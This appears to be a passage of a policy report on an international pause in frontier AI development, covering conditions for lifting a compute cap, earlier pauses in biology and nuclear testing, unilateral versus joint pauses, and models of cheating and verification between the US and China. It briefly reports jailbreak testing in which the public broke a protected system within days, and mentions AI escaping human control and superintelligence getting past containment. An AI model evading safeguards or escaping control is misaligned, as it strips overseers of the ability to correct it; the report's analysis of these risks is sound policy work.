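Finke describes several technical results that could serve as conditions, without recommending any. One is resistance to jailbreaks. Testers with strong incentives together spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected AI system, and none of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When a challenge was open to anyone, several people succeeded within five days. If governments had made the first result their condition, they would have started to loosen the limits because of safeguards that members of the public could break within days.

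Some researchers want mathematical proof that an AI system meets its safety requirements. They would extract the algorithms a neural network has learned and have a computer check a proof about each one. This is less far-fetched now that AI writes computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures. But a proof covers only the requirement people wrote down, and nobody knows how to express "does not harm people" as a mathematical statement.

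Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, hope to list every concept that a model uses to produce its answers. A pause could end once such a list fully explains the behavior of a capable model. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether an explanation is complete, so the parties to the pause would have to invent one.

### A fixed period followed by conditions

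Finke recommends starting with a date, since nobody can write a good condition yet. The cap would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

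The recommendation borrows from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. In 1985 governments were not sure enough of the science to limit any chemicals, so they agreed to study the problem. They added binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would impose limits on AI development immediately and postpone only the rules for loosening them.

A five-year expiry makes sense for a technology that changes so quickly, but it would let a country that wanted the limits to end reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait. In the ozone negotiations, by contrast, countries that wanted limits had to keep negotiating until they got them. Finke suggests that the agreement of only some signatories could be enough, which would remove the veto, though an outvoted country could still look for a reason to withdraw.

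If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a compute cap left unchanged for five years would also become much less restrictive, even if no one had agreed on a condition for loosening it. By the end, a training run at the cap could achieve as much as one 243 times larger could at the start.

A state could withdraw earlier, at four months' notice, by citing extraordinary events. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free of the cap by the time the outside country was ready to train. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements, so most of them require longer notice.

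Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. Governments interpret such clauses broadly. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, President George W. Bush cited threats from terrorists and rogue states, although the treaty was with the Soviet Union. A government that regretted an AI agreement could probably describe any surprising new model as an extraordinary event.

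### How three earlier pauses ended

Scientists and governments have paused dangerous work before, with different rules for when to resume.

| Pause | Planned end | Actual length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments, from July 1974 | An assessment of the hazards and procedures for containing them | 7 months | Agreement on containment |
| Nuclear tests, from October 1958 | One year, then yearly renewal on conditions | 34 months | Soviet tests |
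| US funding of gain-of-function research, from October 2014 | A new policy, expected within a year | 38 months | The new policy |

The recombinant DNA pause began with a letter from a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the committee asked scientists to stop giving bacteria resistance genes they lacked and to stop joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but everyone observed the moratorium.

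Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to review the research and its possible hazards. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* describes the two principles they adopted. Researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment, and the effectiveness of the containment should match the estimated risk.

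The scientists agreed on a way to proceed before they knew how dangerous the experiments were, using stronger physical and biological barriers where the risk looked greater. AI developers have no comparable barriers for a superintelligence, which might work out how to get past any they built. The biologists had also paused two narrow kinds of experiment before gene cloning became an industry, whereas a pause in AI would interrupt the main work of some of the world's most valuable companies.

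The nuclear test moratorium combined a date with conditions. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) offered to suspend American tests for one year from the start of negotiations. After that, the United States would renew the suspension each year if an inspection system was working and wider arms control talks were making progress. The negotiations opened on October 31, 1958. A week later, in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) complained that the Soviet Union was still testing but kept the American suspension in place.

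Experts from both sides had agreed that summer that monitoring would be technically possible. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, the record of a December 1959 White House discussion, explains why their agreement broke down. They had based their estimates for underground explosions largely on a single test. Further American tests in October 1958 showed that the proposed system would detect less than they had thought. A country might also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern, which would cost $20 million to $50 million to dig.

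Lobbying began as the deadline approached. Time reported that after almost no public debate during the moratorium's first year, the issue "burst into politics" when Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York called for new tests. At the December meeting, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that 80% of the responsible congressional committee wanted to resume in January. Vice President Richard Nixon thought public opinion would not let the president order tests within 60 days. Officials considered privately extending the moratorium week by week, but Nixon worried that this could make it indefinite.

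Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing once the moratorium's end date passed, but promised to announce any resumption first. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested for another 20 months. On September 1, 1961, after months of secret preparation, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 tests. President Kennedy described the series in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962) and vowed never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium".

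The deadline did attract lobbyists, as Finke would expect, but they did not get the tests they wanted. The secret preparations came after the date had passed, so removing a date doesn't stop a country from getting ready to restart.

Kennedy also rejected trying another such moratorium while keeping American laboratories ready to test, because top scientists will not concentrate on an experiment that may never happen. AI companies would find it easier to stay ready, because their engineers and data centers would be busy serving customers and could return to training quickly. That would make a pause in AI easier to end on schedule, but also easier to break.

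The U.S. pause on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, had an administrative condition for ending. In October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals, until it adopted a new policy. Officials allowed six months for expert advice and three for writing the policy, but the advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment and did not finish their recommendations until 2016. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on December 19, 2017, the day the government issued its new rules for reviewing such projects.

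Experts were still divided. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the new rules "a small step forward". They allowed a dangerous experiment only if no safer one could answer the same question equally well. Lipsitch pointed out that a researcher could always meet this requirement by asking a narrow enough question, such as whether a particular strain could easily evolve to spread among ferrets. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University wanted to see the rules working before the pause ended.

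Publishing the rules met the condition but did not settle the argument about risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, a presidential order of May 5, 2025 gave officials 120 days to revise or replace a 2024 policy that was due to take effect the next day. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the new policy came in July 2026, about ten months late, and ended federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill could also end with its condition met and the argument about risk unsettled.

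Both pauses with a target length lasted about three times as long as planned. This is some evidence that governments won't rush to restart, but neither pause halted a profitable industry. The delays also did less harm than similar delays might in AI, where chips and untested ideas could accumulate for two extra years.

### Who would judge the condition

One option is a council of AI safety experts whose approval would raise the cap. The parties could ask it to compare the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. This question matters most, but Finke expects governments to resist leaving it to the council. They may weigh unemployment against the risk of extinction differently from the council, or be more or less cautious. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a set list of problems. That would be easier, but someone would still have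 to decide whether solving them was enough.

The nuclear talks ran into the same difficulty. The president blamed their lack of progress partly on "politically guided Soviet experts". His secretary of state, Christian Herter, admitted he could not tell from the technical reports whether the experts were getting anywhere. The White House science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, said scientists could estimate how large an explosion the system would detect, but policymakers had to decide whether this was good enough (State Department record). AI experts could likewise estimate how often a safety method fails, but governments would have to decide how much risk to accept.

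Finke would leave the final decision to governments, hoping that the more cautious ones would keep the conditions from becoming too lax and the less cautious ones would keep them from becoming too strict. Voters could at least hold some of those governments responsible. But these governments would also be under pressure from their own AI companies, so they should have to publish the experts' advice before deciding.

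Scher and colleagues list an established consensus on alignment methods among their conditions for lifting the limits. How well this condition works depends heavily on how many experts must agree. Suppose each of 12 experts independently has a 90% chance of approving a safe restart. All 12 approve only 28% of the time, but at least eight, or two-thirds, approve more than 99% of the time. If the restart is unsafe and each expert has a 30% chance of approving it, at least eight approve about 1% of the time. Real experts read the same papers and share some blind spots, so a two-thirds vote would be less reliable than in this example. It would still prevent one or two holdouts from prolonging a pause indefinitely.

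If too few experts ever agree, whether the limits continue depends on the default. When changing the default takes a unanimous vote, a single government can keep the limits in place indefinitely if they continue by default, or end them if they lapse by default. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty with no exit terms generally continues until all parties consent to end it. Under Finke's five-year term, the default is for the limits to end.

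Continuing the pause is the safer default if a mistaken restart could be irreversible, but governments that fear being trapped may refuse to sign. Regular votes that need only a large majority to lift the limits would reduce that fear. Raising the cap in small steps would also help, because experts would have to judge only the next slightly larger models, not superintelligence. Governments could stop after a bad step, but they might not be able to reverse it, because the new models could already have helped companies find better training methods that would still work after governments lowered the cap again.

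## Whether a pause would hold against rivals

The Soviet Union ended the nuclear test moratorium by resuming testing, although the United States had not tested for almost three years. A pause in AI development could end the same way if a rival kept working, openly or in secret. How long a developer can safely stop depends on its lead and on whether it would notice a rival's progress in time to respond.

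### The dispute over stopping alone

By early November 2026, Scott Alexander had published *Against SURA*, attacking a view he saw spreading among people worried about AI, "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition of the view, which holds that safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect others to keep racing, and that their safety-minded employees should quit, including those who work on alignment. A safety-minded country should likewise restrict AI even if it expects its rivals to continue. Alexander complains that supporters have no plan for what happens if the race goes on without them.

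Alexander calls any global pause, including the scenario he helped write, "Plan A" and everything else "Plan C". He prefers Plan A but thinks it probably won't happen, and that many of the futures in which humanity survives therefore depend on Plan C. He believes calls to stop unilaterally ruin the chance of surviving under Plan C.

Under Plan C, as Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the safety-minded companies first widen their lead as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up. This is much like the surgical pause from the 2023 debate, except that the companies would arrange it themselves.

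Others share Alexander's worry about stopping alone. Decker thinks that if the leading companies paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would then take more risks. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in June that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers continued. The company still wanted developers to prepare a way to slow down or pause in case AI began improving itself faster than society could manage.

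Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's strongest point, that the world should prepare for a global pause to fail. But he thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a "damn good reason" to continue. He isn't sure how calls to stop affect Plan C, but he expects reasonable calls to help it. He also thinks people clearly have an effect when they quit a leading company and raise the alarm.

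Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that Plan C rests on the same reasoning as openly nationalist calls to win the race, namely that AI is dangerous, that we are the good guys, and that we should therefore build it first. He would judge a strategy by what happens if everyone adopts it, a principle he credits to Alexander's own essays. Plan C does badly by this standard because almost any company can think of itself as the careful one, and if they all speed up for that reason, everyone has less time.

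*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer. Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he would not ask the better companies to stop, just as he would not ask Ukraine to surrender. Pace offers a different analogy. Suppose drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterward. If the government stopped the cartels, it would be unlikely to reward the citizens' militia.

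Pace's analogy is a good guide for a government that can stop every company, because such a government has no reason to exempt the one with the best intentions. The analogy is less useful to someone inside a company who can stop only that company. Alexander's comparison with Ukraine fits that person's situation better, but a country defending itself does not normally put its own allies at risk of extinction.

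### How large a lead the companies have

Plan C requires the careful companies to have a useful lead when the danger arrives. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than one month to spend on alignment.

A month's pause would not achieve much. If safety research worked as well as Gan assumes, a 20% risk of catastrophe would fall to about 18.5% with a one-month pause and about 16% with a three-month pause. In Gan's scenario, a pause in the last two months before top-expert AI raises the risk, so companies that saved their lead for the last possible moment could use up all of it without making anyone safer.

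Alexander could reply that a month's lead for careful companies is better than none, which is true if they would have been in front anyway. But they may have to speed up the whole race to stay in front. Buterin's objection does not depend on the size of the lead, since each company would have the same reason to race for a two-year lead. Mowshowitz's argument doesn't depend on it either, because he hopes that people who stop will persuade others to stop too.

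### Irving's trial pause

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that one frontier company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, announce that it has stopped capability research. The pause could cover only its frontier training runs or its smaller experiments as well. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, then work with other companies and countries to improve the definition. Its capability researchers would move to alignment and product work. If nobody else paused, the company would resume training.

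A trial halt needs much less lead than an indefinite one, because the company risks only the time the trial takes. Even so, a six-week trial would last longer than the whole lead CA23 expects Anthropic to have. Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining suggests that a company will accept some loss, but Irving's proposal also requires stopping other capability research, which Anthropic did not do.

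Irving also disputes Alexander's view that companies would more easily agree to pause on the condition that others do. A company that made this promise would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors' behavior and intentions, which Irving doubts companies tend to do. His own proposal partly shares this problem, because at the end of the trial the company would have to decide whether its competitors had really paused too, and a competitor could delay that decision by announcing a vague pause.

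A company that pauses alone runs little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement with its rivals. According to Lawfare, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer should pause, other developers should pause work on similar models, and all of them should resume after meeting set safety thresholds. Such a scheme can break American antitrust law, depending on how firmly the companies commit to it. Irving's trial could therefore start at once, while Alexander's pause among safety-minded companies might need help from the government.

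### The gap between the United States and China

Lifland's proposal for an immediate American pause is much like Irving's trial. Lifland wants the United States to stop AI research and development, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down.

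People often confuse a unilateral pause with a joint one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead, while the supporter keeps describing a pause in which both countries stop training models but keep running existing ones. The size of the American lead limits how long the United States could pause alone and, in a joint pause, determines how much time there would be to respond to cheating.

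Most estimates put Chinese models about half a year behind American ones. Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States halted development, the nearest Chinese company could catch up in about six months. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months for the American lead. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are about six to eight months behind the frontier. Comparisons of released models may understate the American lead, because the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released.

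The gap in compute is wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The estimate compares two sites, so the ratio between the countries' total compute may be quite different.

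Both gaps are far shorter than the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks alignment requires, so an American pause of that length would need China to take part.

### How a follower catches a leader that has stopped

A six-month lead does not necessarily mean that a rival catches up in six months. Gan assumes that a follower improves in two ways, through its own research and by learning from the leader:

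follower's speed = own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

Gan calls the learning "diffusion", and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion is fast while the leader is far ahead, but it slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy. The follower has to close the last part of the gap mainly through its own research.

If own research proceeds at a constant speed, the time to catch up is

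*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*,

where *u* is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of own research when the leader stops. Suppose diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap each month and starts 3.9 times as fast as own research. Then *T* is 1.59/0.133, or about 12 months. The follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the remaining 31%.

The 12 months are an assumption. Gan took both the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the full version, where research speeds up as AI improves, diffusion has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in 6 months, the same as Scher and colleagues' estimate. If it also had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

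Better security would give the leader more time. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. The research transparency in Plan A would shorten it.

Gan also calculates the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country. The result depends heavily on whether a country that reaches top-expert AI can end the danger from the other's program, for example through a defensive intervention. If it can't, the other country keeps developing AI and adding to the risk.

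| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe if the first to arrive ends the danger | Chance if the other continues |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader alone gives 5% of its compute to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader alone uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

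If the first arrival ends the danger, the chance of catastrophe is only slightly lower with a 12-month joint pause (27%) than with a unilateral one (29%). The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer without letting the follower overtake the leader. If the other country continues after the first arrival, even a two-year joint pause leaves most of the danger in place, so an agreement would also have to cover the years after development resumes.

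The row on older models shows how a rule that slows development in one country can make the world less safe, even if it makes that country safer when considered alone. The lag slows the leader late in development, which gives the rival time to catch up. This result comes from a much longer lag than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, so his waiting period should have a much smaller effect.

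### Why the time to respond shrinks during a pause

In a joint pause, each country stops capability research but keeps buying chips to serve its customers. The visible gap between their best models stays the same, but a country that starts cheating later has more compute to cheat with. With compute doubling every six months, a follower that cheats from the start needs 12 months to overtake the paused leader. If it starts cheating after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7.

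Gan then asks whether both countries would still choose to cooperate. The answer depends on how much each country values four outcomes:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both keep to the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other cheats | 0.6 |

A country that cheats and gets caught in time ends up in a race, worth 1.0. If the chance of that is *p*, cheating pays less than cooperating when

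*p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2 < 2.5,

or when *p* is above about 32%. With less time to catch a cheat, inspectors must find evidence at a faster rate, which costs more. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the monitoring cost Gan chose, cooperation remains worthwhile only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up.

Under these assumptions, the countries can sustain a pause through month 18.9. If the agreement also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, cooperation is safer for both and the limit moves to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8. Gan's example is a 36-month pause, and it does not break down at month 31.8 because from then on the planned restart comes before cheating could succeed.

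These dates are sensitive to the inputs:

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Matched and verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the calculation |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The leader needs two months to restart its program | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
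| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower does more of its own research and learns less from the leader | 8.0 |
| The follower learns nothing from the leader | Never worthwhile |

In Gan's main example, the follower's own research corresponds to only 1.7% of the leader's compute. In the row for a follower that does more of its own research, the figure is about 7%, the ratio Epoch AI found between the two data centers. If the national ratio were similar, the follower would catch up in 9.1 months at the start, and the pause could hold for only eight months.

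The game's values are also invented, and some are less alarming than the rest of Gan's scenario. Gan assumes that governments see a 40% risk in a race, but the figure in the scenario is 80%. With the scenario's own risks, the leader would at first rather wait than join such a deadly race, even after catching the follower racing. The follower would know this and have little reason to fear detection. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable and the leader's threat to join it more believable, so cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

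A government worried about extinction might also find Gan's standard of deterrence too weak. The standard requires only a 32% chance of catching a cheat, so a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Reducing that figure to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

However, overtaking may matter less than Gan's game implies. A follower that cheated from the start of a three-year pause and met no response would pass the frozen leader. But it would then have nobody to learn from, and the leader would still reach top-expert AI first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead would be decisive only if the follower could exploit it before then, for instance in a military conflict.

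### What this means for a five-year pause

Plan A's main pause lasts about 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation survives in Gan's main example. Extending the same equations to month 60 gives a catch-up time of about five weeks. Deterrence would then require more than six times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

The United States and China would also be close to equal by that stage of Plan A, which makes the problem worse. When two countries are equal, one that cheats takes the lead immediately, so the risk depends on how quickly it can gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a decisive advantage requires as much progress as a full-speed program would make in 12 months at the start of the pause. By month 60, a country that cheats using all that additional compute could make the same progress in about 16 days.

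But these figures assume that a secret program can draw on a country's growing stock of compute. If a covert project had only the small hidden stock that Plan A predicts, Gan's figures would greatly overstate the danger of secret cheating. They would still be relevant to open cheating, in which a government expels the inspectors and takes over its data centers. To prevent that, Plan A relies on the threat to destroy chips.

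Slower growth in compute would help in either case. If compute doubled about every 18 months instead of every six, the catch-up time in Gan's main example would still be about seven months at the end of a five-year pause. This estimate leaves out better algorithms, which would let a cheater do more with the same chips, but it still supports restricting chip production rather than letting it grow fourfold each year.

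### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

Gan assumes that each country would cheat if it could get away with it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), by philosophers at KU Leuven and their co-authors, examines when a country would prefer to pause even without inspectors. It describes two states that each choose between racing toward superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. In this scenario, a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers.

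The choice depends on four things:

- how far ahead the leader is;
- how much more the winner gets than the loser, *W*, which runs from 0 to 1;
- how bad a catastrophe would be, *C*, compared with a safe victory worth 1;
- how uncertain the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence.

A simplified calculation for two equally capable states shows how the first three interact. Suppose that a state racing alone is sure to win, that pausing removes the risk, and that each has an even chance of winning safely if both pause. Losing safely is worth 1 − *W*. If racing carries a risk *r*, a state does better by pausing alongside its rival when

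1 − *W*/2 > (1 − *r*) − *r* × *C*, or *C* > *W*/(2*r*) − 1.

If the winner takes everything and the risk of catastrophe is 15%, a pause holds only if a catastrophe would be more than 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. For a government that sees less risk, the threshold rises to 9 times at 5% and 49 times at 1%. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the threshold at 15% risk drops to 1.3 times. A government that thinks a catastrophe would mean extinction might consider it even 49 times as bad as victory is good, but leaders who think mainly about their rivals might not.

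Passing the threshold does not guarantee a pause. In this example, a state whose rival races still does better by racing too, because the risk exists either way and pausing only gives up the chance to win. Both would prefer a joint pause, but each needs to believe that the other will keep to it. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust. They identify three others:

| Situation | What the states do |
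|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause because they fear catastrophe more than defeat |
| Preemption | Both race because they fear defeat more |
| Subversion | The leader pauses, but the follower races to overtake it |

Preemption is most likely when the two rivals are nearly equal, since a small burst of speed could then decide the race. Subversion is the main danger if the United States pauses without China. The United States might be far enough ahead to prefer caution, while China might see the pause as its best opportunity to take the lead.

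Roussel and colleagues think a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible because more people see superintelligence as dangerous. They cite the open letters of 2023 and polls in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe. American polls do not measure how China's leaders weigh the risk, and they have not yet changed the White House's position. Trump's statement that whoever wins superintelligence wins is close to an assumption that *W* equals 1.

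In Roussel and colleagues' model, fear of catastrophe makes racing less attractive and a moratorium easier to sustain. In Gan's model, too much fear can also weaken an agreement, because a government terrified of a race may not carry out its threat to restart one. Fear helps most when both governments share it, because if only one is afraid, the other can cheat and expect no response.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centers

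Both models simplify verification. Gan reduces it to a cost and a rate of discovery, and Roussel and colleagues leave it out of the basic choice. In practice, verification would depend on declarations, chip counts and audits like those in Plan A.

Before inspections start, negotiators have to agree on what the pause freezes. *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* describes two ways to stop at today's frontier. Governments could freeze each company where it is, or let the others reach the leader's level and stop there. China would presumably prefer to catch up, and Plan A allows this to make the deal fair. But a lead gives the leader time to respond to cheating, so letting others catch up could make an agreement easier to sign but harder to enforce.

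Discovering a violation is only useful if there is still time to act. American officials assessing the START treaty on nuclear weapons separated collecting information from judging how much a violation mattered and taking countermeasures in time. In Gan's main example, inspectors who needed ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start of a pause but too slow a year later, when the follower could overtake the leader in 8.6 months. A long agreement therefore needs inspections that get faster each year.

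Counting chips would do little to detect research into better algorithms, and inspections can reveal military and commercial secrets. Gan includes the financial cost of monitoring but leaves out this loss of security, which could lead a government to refuse inspections it could easily afford.

### Chips that cannot train

Krueger's proposal to replace training chips with chips that can only run approved models would make the inspectors' job easier. Running a finished model leaves its weights unchanged, so a manufacturer could wire one model's weights permanently into a chip. The chip could then run that model, but it couldn't train it further or run a different one.

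If every new chip could run only approved models, companies could serve more customers without giving anyone much more compute for training. The time to respond before a rival catches up would then shrink mainly if algorithms improved or someone built ordinary chips in secret.

The idea has several weaknesses. Millions of existing chips can already train models, so governments would still have to collect them or watch them for years. Inspectors would also need to examine chip designs and compare samples with what the factories produced. If researchers found a dangerous fault in an approved model, they could not correct the weights in chips already in use. They could filter the model's answers or switch the chips off, but a full repair would require new chips.

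Chips that cannot train could also help someone train a model elsewhere. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into running a model to produce attempts at a task. An approved model could solve millions of problems on permitted chips, and a hidden project could then train its own model on the answers. An approved model might also be able to design better training methods at the expert level where Plan A would pause. Governments would therefore have to monitor how people used the permitted chips as well as how many chips that can train remained.
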